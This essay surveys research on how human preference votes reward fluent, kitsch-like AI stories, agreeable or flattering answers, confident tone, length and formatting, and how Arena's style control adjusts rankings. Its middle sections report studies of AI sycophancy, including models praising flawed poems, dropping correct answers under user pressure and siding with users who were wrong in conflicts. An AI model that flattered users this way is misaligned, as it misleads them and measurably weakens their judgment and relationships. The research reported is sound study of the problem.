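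Reber and his co-authors distinguish perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising what something is, from conceptual fluency, the ease of connecting it with what one already knows. In a printed story, a clear typeface and short, regular sentences would increase perceptual fluency, and a familiar plot and familiar feelings would increase conceptual fluency. A rater comparing two stories can easily mistake either kind of fluency for good writing, because the pleasure it gives seems to come from the story.

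The fluency theory doesn't predict that people will always prefer the easier text. Ortlieb and Carbon cite a 2014 study by Albrecht and Carbon, who found that fluency makes reactions stronger, not necessarily more positive, so an unpleasant picture can seem more unpleasant when it is easy to process. They also cite evidence that people like ambiguous images more when they report a moment of insight while looking at them. The theory concerns the experience of processing and leaves out content, which also matters. Research on sonnets and haiku found that the best predictors of how much readers liked a poem were how vivid its imagery was and how pleasant and strong its emotions were.

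A later theory by Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr, the Pleasure-Interest Model, tries to explain why difficult art attracts people. A quick, automatic reaction comes first, and fluency makes it pleasant. Some people then think further, either because the work seems to require it or because they want to learn something. This second stage can produce interest, or boredom if there is nothing more to find. If this is right, a rater who votes right after reading each story once will mostly record the first reaction, and participants paid for each session have little reason to go on to the second stage.

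### Feelings the reader brings along

The critic I. A. Richards, who gave Cambridge students unsigned poems, described a similar shortcut decades before this research. *Practical Criticism* (Richards, 1929) lists the stock response as one of ten difficulties of criticism. A stock response is a set of views and feelings that readers already have and that a poem merely triggers. A poem about a mother's grave, for example, can move a reader who has hardly noticed its words. Richards thought that stock responses help explain why some poems are popular. He considered some of them good and others bad, since people couldn't get through an ordinary day if they had to work out a fresh reaction to everything.

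Davis quotes George Orwell's summary of the students' comments. Some praised a sentimental ballad by the army chaplain known as Woodbine Willie, while one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins "the worst poem I have ever read". Orwell concluded that many people who say they love poetry can't tell a good poem from a bad one. He picked out the most startling remarks, so they are weak evidence of how common such judgments were. Still, the students had chosen to spend time on poetry, which suggests that a taste for ready-made feeling isn't limited to people who rarely read.

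In *Kitsch and Art*, the philosopher Tomáš Kulka (1996) tried to define kitsch, a kind of work that depends on such reactions, by three conditions. Kitsch depicts a subject charged with stock emotions, people can identify the subject instantly and effortlessly, and the work does not substantially enrich their associations with it. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet meets all three conditions. It reminds its owner of a happy trip, people recognize the tower at once, and the magnet adds little to what the owner already associates with Paris.

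Klinge and colleagues argue that language models tend to write kitsch. Their story about Sam, who drinks and has lost his daughter, can be compared on each mark of kitsch with Tom's story, which won the competition.

Both stories are about a parent who has failed a child, an emotionally charged subject. GPT-4o's story adds details that would move almost anyone. Ellie was five, with "golden curls", and her toy lion lies "untouched" beside the road where a car hit her. The competition winner keeps to Tom's bottle, the passing joggers and one memory of a playground.

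Sam's story is also easy to interpret. The memory of the accident is "a raw, jagged knife", and the narrator explains that Ellie would still be alive if Sam had been outside with her. Tom's story never explains his guilt. Readers see him shouting Bella's name while other parents clutch their children, and have to work out that they are seeing him as frightened strangers see him.

The third mark is the hardest to apply, because readers bring different associations. Sam's story ends with "a flicker of resolve", which confirms what most people already believe about drink, guilt and second chances. In Tom's story, people protect their children from a grieving father, and not every reader will have thought of grief that way. On this reading, Sam's story has all three marks, while Tom's clearly has only the first.

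The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-4o, because Klinge and colleagues gave it only a one-sentence premise, which asked for "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss" and left out the details that made Tom's story distinctive. A person working from the same sentence might also have written something generic. Klinge and colleagues could have given human writers the same premises to find out how much of the difference comes from the model.

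It is also debatable whether a story about a child's death can be kitsch at all. Ortlieb and Carbon thought that Kulka's definition should require positive emotion, and proposed a formula in which each factor runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{kitschiness} = \text{positive emotion} \times \text{identifiability} \times \text{conventionality}$$

The factors are multiplied, so a low score on any one keeps the total low. A painting of puppies might score 0.9 on each, for a total of 0.73. If Sam's story scores 0.1 for positive emotion and 0.9 on the others, its total is only 0.08. Ortlieb also co-wrote the study of GPT-4o's stories, which treats sadness as a stock emotion. Under the narrower definition, only the hopeful ending of Sam's story comes close to kitsch.

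### Do readers see it too?

Participants in Klinge and colleagues' study also marked which story in each pair was kitschier, and their answers depended heavily on which of four definitions of kitsch they had chosen.

| What kitsch means to the reader | Readers | Votes naming the AI story as kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more, if they found it kitschier | Same chance, if they found the human story kitschier |
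|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |

The readers who took kitsch to mean easy reading provide the most direct test of fluency. The estimated chance that they enjoyed the AI story more was 80% when they thought it was the easier one and 52% when they thought the human story was easier. However, there were only 17 of these readers, and someone who enjoys a story may remember it as easy. The readers who associated kitsch with emotion nearly always gave that label to the AI story, but the label made a smaller difference to which story they enjoyed more.

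Klinge and colleagues call kitsch an almost necessary consequence of how developers train language models. Models first learn to predict the next piece of text, which favours common phrases and feelings, and preference training then rewards whatever has wide appeal. "Almost necessary" seems too strong, because different training can produce less conventional prose. Copies of GPT-4o, each trained on one author's books, wrote passages that expert readers preferred to imitations written by people. However, those models worked from detailed summaries and did not have to invent a story.

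### Originals and parodies before AI

Readers' liking for simplified or sentimental writing is much older than language models. In the early twentieth century, American researchers built tests that asked people to pick a real poem out of a group that included deliberately spoiled versions. The psychologist Melvin Rigg wrote parodies of many short extracts. One item, described in his *Measuring the Ability to Judge Poetry*, pairs Byron's "She walks in beauty" with a version that begins "My love is very beautiful, as beautiful as night". Byron compares the woman's whole presence to a clear night, but Rigg's parody merely puts the stars in her eyes. More than eighty years later, ChatGPT made the same change in an imitation of Byron, which Klinge and colleagues reprint, by giving its heroine "eyes that shine like stars above".

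The finished test had two forms of 40 pairs each, so someone who guessed every time would score about 20 on either.

| Group | People | Median, form C | Median, form D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school students | 402 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| College undergraduates | 286 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Experts | 50 | 36.7 | 35.6 |

As a group, the high school students preferred neither the originals nor the parodies. But they weren't all guessing, because their scores on the two forms, taken on separate days, had a correlation of 0.72, and guessers' scores would have been unrelated. Guessing makes a score on 40 pairs vary by about three points, and a correlation of 0.72 implies that the students' underlying tendencies varied by about five. A student five points below the middle would typically choose about 15 originals and 25 parodies. So the even split probably combines many students who consistently preferred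 the parodies with many who consistently preferred the originals, just as an even vote between two stories can combine opposite tastes.

The experts did far better, but Rigg had also relied on expert opinion to confirm which version of each pair was better, so the test's design accounted for some of their agreement with the answers. A quarter of the high school students scored above the average undergraduate, and Rigg concluded that the ability to judge poetry depends only partly on training.

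Rigg's test followed one by Abbott and Trabue, which Columbia University's Teachers College published in 1921. They took thirteen poems or extracts and made three spoiled versions of each, often by adding false sentiment. Carl Sandburg's "Fog", in which the fog arrives "on little cat feet", became a poem in which the speaker "fondly" asks who sends the fog and an echo credits an all-seeing eye. When 90 University of Michigan seniors who were training to teach English took the test, they chose the original about 53% of the time. That was well above the 25% expected from guessing, but they still preferred a spoiled version nearly half the time. The total doesn't show how many of their mistakes were for the sentimental versions.

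These tests have weaknesses. Roland Holmes (1957) reviewed them in a thesis, *The construction and evaluation of a test of the appreciation of poetry*, and complained that many of Rigg's extracts were too short to judge and that some students would simply recognise famous lines. A 1925 Harvard Crimson editorial, *A Question of Standards*, objected that Abbott and Trabue were measuring schooling. It argued that a student in 1850 would probably have rejected Sandburg's version because teachers did not yet praise restrained free verse. This is a fair criticism of the Sandburg item, but it applies less well to Byron, whose contemporaries would surely have noticed that Rigg's parody uses "beautiful" twice to fill out a line.

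### In defence of popular taste

Critics of easy writing may simply be defending the taste of educated people. The German psychologist Gustav Fechner complained in 1876 that philosophers theorised about beauty "from above" without asking what people like. He wanted an aesthetics "from below", and studied questions such as which proportions people prefer in a cigar case and why butchers slice sausages diagonally. He also thought a thing's associations are part of its beauty. An orange looks more beautiful than a wooden ball of the same size and colour, presumably because it brings to mind its taste, its smell and the places where it grows.

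Ortlieb and Carbon revive Fechner's complaint and trace the suspicion of easy pleasure to eighteenth-century thinkers who tied beauty to gaining knowledge. They note that Edmund Burke called a clear idea "another name for a little idea". Researchers who study art also tend to be unusually curious and well educated, so they may wrongly treat their own taste for challenge as a general standard. For most of history, art confirmed shared beliefs. Egyptian craftsmen made figures of the goddess Isis nursing her son for more than a thousand years with little change, and nobody thought less of them for being unoriginal.

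A strong argument against requiring good writing to be difficult or novel is that quality depends on what the writing is for. A funeral poem has to comfort distressed people who will hear it once, and it fails if most of them can't follow it, even if it would have rewarded close study. Instructions, news reports and children's stories also need to be easy to understand. The readers who preferred the AI poems may have been sensibly judging them as something to enjoy for a minute.

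The defence is weaker when readers credit a text with qualities it lacks. Porter and Machery's participants said they liked the AI poems and also rated them as more profound and more meaningful. Ratings of different qualities tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.77. This looks like a halo effect, in which the pleasure of understanding a poem raised its ratings for depth. Defending the readers' enjoyment doesn't require accepting their judgment that the poem is profound. Ortlieb and Carbon claim only that the emotional appeal of kitsch is real and deserves study, not that kitsch enriches people's understanding.

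### Telling easy and good from easy and empty

A win rate can't separate the two. Suppose that a story's strength in the Bradley–Terry model is the sum of its quality $q$ and the advantage $e$ it gets from being easy:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = (q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

GPT-4o's stories won 67% of votes, which is log-odds of about 0.71. If being easier added 1.0 to their log-odds, the human stories were better by 0.29 and would win about 57% of votes if both sets were equally easy. If it added only 0.3, GPT-4o's stories were better by 0.41 and would win about 60%. The 67% result is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show which stories were better.

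Comparing texts that are equally easy is the most direct way to separate the effect of ease from that of quality. Evaluators could follow Davis's suggestion and compare AI poems with poems by Frost, Housman or Dorothy Parker, after checking with a separate group of readers that both sets are equally easy to follow. If the AI poems lost their lead, ease would probably explain most of the lead they had in Porter and Machery's experiment. If readers clearly preferred the human poems, that would show that general readers can recognise a better poem when it isn't also harder.

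Evaluators could also make hard poems easier to understand by giving half the readers a short note explaining who the people in Eliot's poem are and what it mocks. Those readers would get a note of the same length on the AI poem, so that neither gets extra attention. If Eliot won many more votes with the notes, some of the votes against him without them came from confusion rather than a considered preference. If his share hardly changed, readers probably understood his poem well enough and still preferred the AI poem.

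To test the prediction of the Pleasure-Interest Model, evaluators could have readers vote after one reading, then reread both texts a week later and vote again. A story that depends on a familiar feeling should lose votes if rereading reveals little more, while one that is simple and well made should keep its share. Evaluators could also ask readers what they remember before they reread. A reader who remembers the parents gathering up their children has kept something the writer added, whereas the memory that a man lost his daughter and felt terrible contains little beyond the premise.

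## Answers that agree with or flatter the rater

Raters in most of the story and poetry experiments had no personal stake in the texts they judged, but someone who asks a model about their own poem, opinion or quarrel does. If the same person then votes on the answers, the vote partly measures how each answer made them feel about themselves. On Arena and in Scale AI's chat application, the person who votes is normally the person who asked. Hiding the models' names and randomizing which side each answer appears on doesn't prevent this, because the flattery is in the answer itself.

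### Agreement, kindness and sycophancy

Suppose a user asks a model for its opinion of their poem about their late grandmother's kitchen. One line describes a clock she wound every Sunday that nobody winds now. The poem ends with two lines about how love never dies. The user says the line about the clock is the best one and the poem is ready to send to a magazine.

One reply might be, "You're right about the clock. It shows that she's gone without your having to say so." This agreement is warranted because the line is good for the reason given. Another might be, "I can tell how much she meant to you. I'd end on the clock, though, because the last two lines explain what it already shows." This is kind, because it softens a criticism without withdrawing it. A third might be, "This is breathtaking. Don't change a word, and send it out today." This is sycophancy, because it tells the user what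 they hoped to hear about an ending that needs work. The user may well vote for it, since people who ask for feedback often can't see the flaw.

One way to detect sycophancy is to change what the user says about a text and see whether the AI's feedback changes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. Five AI assistants gave warmer feedback when the user claimed to like or to have written the piece, and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model. Excluding ties, its feedback was more positive than its feedback on a neutral prompt 94.7% of the time when the user claimed to like the piece, and 2.2% of the time when the user claimed to dislike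 it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that assistants gave up correct answers when users doubted them, shifted their answers towards a user's guess, and repeated a user's mistakes. One assistant could identify John Donne as the author of his poem "Song", but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user credited her. These cases all involve claims that can be checked. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe another kind, social sycophancy, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Here a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. If a user confesses to wrongdoing and the model answers "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user even though it disagrees with what they said.

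### What past votes rewarded

Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for preference training. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula like the Bradley–Terry model, with a sum of features in place of a model's strength:

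$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight that raters seem to give the feature is $\alpha_i$. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

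Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, applied the same formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4-Turbo to label 29 properties. In the 388 conversations where the user had expressed an opinion, voters favoured support for that opinion more than any other property. Voters also cared less about errors than GPT-4-Turbo did when it acted as a judge. All else equal, they chose the answer with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo, and they showed no preference for avoiding minor errors. The comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo because it also decided what counted as an error. A voter who disagreed with it about an error, or who couldn't check a fact, would appear to care less about errors.

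Li and colleagues found that, in 401 requests containing a mistake or bias, voters paid little attention to how well the answer corrected it. But neither analysis separated the advantage of agreeing with users who were right from that of agreeing with users who were wrong. If a user correctly says that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, the answer that agrees should win. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in three collections of votes. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won, minus the share in which the less agreeable one won.

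| Votes | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the votes don't show a general taste for flattery, since much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. That is reasonable for the totals, but the Arena figure for invalid moral claims is worrying, because when users were wrong about how to treat someone, the answer that took their side won by a wide margin. The table doesn't adjust for other differences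 between the answers, such as length, which may explain some of that margin.

### Rating advice about one's own conduct

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to compare how people rate advice with how it affects them. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read one reply, which either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o.

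The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the approving AI, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
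| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People gave higher ratings to advice that approved of their behavior, and that advice made them less willing to apologize. In their messages, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. A friendly tone had no reliable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the harm came from the approval rather than the warmth. Telling people that the reply came from AI lowered their ratings of it but didn't protect them from its influence.

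The experiments have two limits as evidence about votes. Each participant rated only one adviser, so nobody chose between an approving and a disapproving answer. The disapproving answers were also severe. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o in the live chat to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the recalled conflicts were probably not the user's fault, so a model that condemned those users would have deserved its lower rating. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

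In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations about personal matters with three unlabelled AIs: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to an affirming AI felt better supported than those who had talked to a neutral one, but didn't rate it reliably higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

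These reasons suggest that raters can distinguish being understood from getting good advice, but that a single vote combines the two. Whether this is a defect depends on what the person is using the AI for. Someone who wants company at the end of a bad day may reasonably choose the AI that understands them, while someone deciding whether to leave a job needs good advice more.

### Evidence that people resist flattery

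Other experiments found little or no preference for flattery among human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to produce a plain version, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdicts split about evenly between the two versions. LLM judges usually chose the flattering one.

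With 100 pairs, the 50% rate measured for people is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%. The experiment therefore rules out a strong human preference for this kind of flattery, but not a modest one such as the 53% that Prolific's estimate implies. The gap between people and LLM judges is far too large to be chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people liked an AI less when it was made more sycophantic. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic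 one was 59 points more likely. Participants rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less keen to use it again, although that evidence was weaker.

On average, the ordinary AI also moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Despite its slant, the AI apparently gave people enough information to reconsider, and it made them more accurate in the tasks with correct answers. Raters may therefore prefer a one-sided answer because it is useful rather than because it flatters them.

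### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears if approval rises with agreeableness up to a point and then levels off or falls. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found this pattern when they showed about 1,000 people replies to workplace and personal conflicts at five levels, from critical to effusive. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or mildly supportive levels, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth generally peaked at mild support, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again at the most flattering level.

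Experiments got different results because they compared different levels of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared a condemning AI with an approving one, and people preferred the approving one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable AI with an even more agreeable one, and people approved of the more agreeable one less. Naveed and Fain tested both ranges with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one version. They rated the accuracy-first version lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction, by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on five-point scales. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

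The level of agreement that people like most may not be the most accurate. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. A ranking by votes could therefore penalize extreme flattery but still favour a model that gives in too easily. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

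The effect of flattery on ratings probably also depends on how obvious it is. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, one sample answer to a question about exercise opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which many readers would find silly. The approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave reasons for siding with the user, and participants called the approving AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. People who notice flattery react in different ways. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who found its feedback meaningless once it seemed willing to validate anything, and others who valued the same behaviour as emotional support. Users also complained openly after a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew.

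Flattery plausibly works better on the person it addresses than on a bystander, but the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were reading praise for somebody else's opinion, which some of them may not have shared. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the approving AI's advantage in rated quality was larger for imagined disputes than for people's own, but participants in the imagined disputes also read one fixed reply and couldn't argue with it. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by having the user and a stranger rate the same answers.

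People's preference for affirming AI seems to persist with longer use, at least over three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal topics with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI every other day, or use no AI. The affirming AI's users kept rating their conversations as more helpful, and increasingly felt that it understood them. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral AI's users, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A rating taken right after a conversation would miss this lower satisfaction.

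### Bringing in a third party

The obvious remedy is to show the same request and answers to someone with no stake in them. If users choose the flattering comments on their own poems 60% of the time, and experienced poets choose the same comments 45% of the time, the 15-point gap estimates the effect of being the author. The gap also includes any difference in skill, and asking experienced poets to choose between comments on their own poems would help to separate the two. Outsiders should also be told what the user wanted, since they lack information that the user has. For example, if the poem is for a family funeral next week, encouragement is more useful than a lesson on endings.

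Third-party raters aren't the ones being flattered, but a persuasive wrong answer can still mislead them. Sharma and colleagues wrote two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed as persuasively as possible. Five people compared each pair. These raters weren't the people who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Third-party raters therefore need time and access to sources to judge factual answers, and some knowledge of poetry to judge feedback on a poem.

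Using an LLM judge as the third party is risky because such judges often chose the flattering answer, but they may recognise flattery well when asked about it directly. Yu and Rau had four language models rate replies on six statements, including whether the AI was just telling the user what they wanted to hear. The models' ratings rose across the five levels much as people's did, although models and people used the scale differently. An evaluator could use these ratings to find conversations where the winning answer was much more sycophantic than the losing one, and send them to human experts.

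Evaluators can also test for flattery without raters by varying the request. If a model praises a poem when the user claims to have written it and criticises the same poem when the user credits a stranger, its praise is weak evidence of the poem's quality. Evaluators don't have to agree on how good the poem is to use this test. A reply to the author may reasonably be gentler, so the useful comparison is whether both replies identify the same faults, such as a weak ending.

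For past conversations, evaluators can follow Bhattacharjee and colleagues and report votes separately by whether the user was right. A model may deserve its wins if they come mainly when users are right, but it needs a closer look if they come mainly when users are wrong. Subtracting points for all agreement would be a mistake, because it would also penalize the reply that correctly praised the line about the clock.

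## Length, formatting and tone, and how to adjust for them

An answer can also win votes by sounding confident, looking well organised or being long enough to seem thorough. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave language models hidden instructions about tone, then had them write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model admitted that it knew little about the drink if told to be cautious, but gave a recipe straight away if told to be authoritative. Paid raters then marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

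| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which raters marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters marked errors least often in the authoritative outputs, which had the most errors of the three types by the researchers' count. Raters marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of that rate in the authoritative ones. The true error rates are uncertain because each of the researchers' percentages rests on about 60 outputs, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But even after large corrections, the results would still show that raters trusted a confident tone far too much.

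In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an output's overall score. One group of raters marked the errors, and another scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less, probably because a rater sees a refusal at once but has to look up a fact. The estimates may understate how much people care about accuracy, because they rely on error marks from raters who miss most errors.

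Raters who marked errors as well as giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely. Asking raters to check the facts before they vote is therefore a simple way to improve ratings. It doesn't remove the halo effect, though. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to the wrong request, the raters also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic didn't make its facts less accurate.

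### Length and layout in past votes

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared winning and losing answers in 49,865 Arena votes. Winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. A better model may also use more bold text, so these differences don't show that voters like it for its own sake.

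To isolate formatting, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a given feature and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 87% of the time. Of six openly available models trained to predict preferences, four chose the bold version more than 95% of the time, and the other two chose it 78% and 38% of the time.

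Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs from which they had removed all bold text, and it chose the bold version of a response 57.5% of the time. After they added pairs in which the bold version always won, equal to 0.7% of the original data, it chose the bold version 88% of the time. The experiment measures bias only in models, because the researchers didn't show the matched pairs to people.

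In Scale AI's chat application, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (Tokens are the word pieces that models read and write.) Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) gives this some support. It compared votes on the same stored text when it appeared all at once and when it unfolded on the screen. Voters called the instant version "complete" 23 percentage points less often and "superficial" 12 points more often.

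### Adding style to the formula

Style control is a way of estimating how a ranking would look if every answer had the same length and formatting. The Arena team introduced it in August 2024, after people asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method. The team measured each answer's length in tokens and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. They then added the differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

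$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = (b_A - b_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Here $p$ is A's chance of winning, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the models' strengths. Each $z$ is a difference in one feature, and each $\gamma$ is the weight voters seem to give that feature. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the strengths and weights together. It can separate the two because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter.

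LMSYS divided each difference between two answers, such as the difference in token count, by the total for both, because 20 extra tokens are far more noticeable in a short answer than in a long one. The result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

A simplified case with only two models and one feature shows what the adjustment does. Suppose that model A wins 60% of 1,000 votes against model B. A's answer is the longer one in 800 of these votes, and A wins 65% of them. A's answer is shorter in the other 200, and A wins 40% of those. Let $s$ be A's lead in strength and $\gamma$ the advantage of being longer. Then

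$$s + \gamma = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s - \gamma = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} = -0.41$$

Half the sum of the two equations gives $s = 0.107$, so A would win about 53% of the time at equal length. Half the difference gives $\gamma = 0.51$, so being longer multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.67. Adjusting for length shrinks A's lead on Arena's scale from 70 points to 19.

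The adjustment also makes the result less certain. The unadjusted win rate has a 95% interval of 57% to 63%, so A is clearly ahead. The adjusted interval is wider, about 49% to 57%, because half of the estimate depends on the 200 votes in which A's answer was shorter. An evaluator would need more votes to show that A is better at equal length, preferably votes in which A's answer was shorter.

### Which models moved

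The table gives some of the ranks that LMSYS reported before and after the adjustment.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT stayed first throughout. LMSYS also said that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, although it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult requests.

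Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, while no formatting feature had more than 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain lists, so the weight of lists includes some of the effect of length if the formula has no separate term for length. The individual weights therefore don't reliably predict how voters would respond if an answer gained a list and nothing else changed.

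In April 2025, LMArena added emojis and emotional tone to its ranking adjustment (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each answer into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Emojis had almost no effect of their own. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

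Tone is even harder to separate from quality than length is. LMArena's sample of a negative answer responds to a puzzle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The answer calls one detail unnecessary and concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter could reject it for its manner or for its arithmetic. The sample of a very negative answer bluntly dismisses a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, which is arguably appropriate. Such appropriate bluntness may be why very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, although negative answers usually lost to neutral ones.

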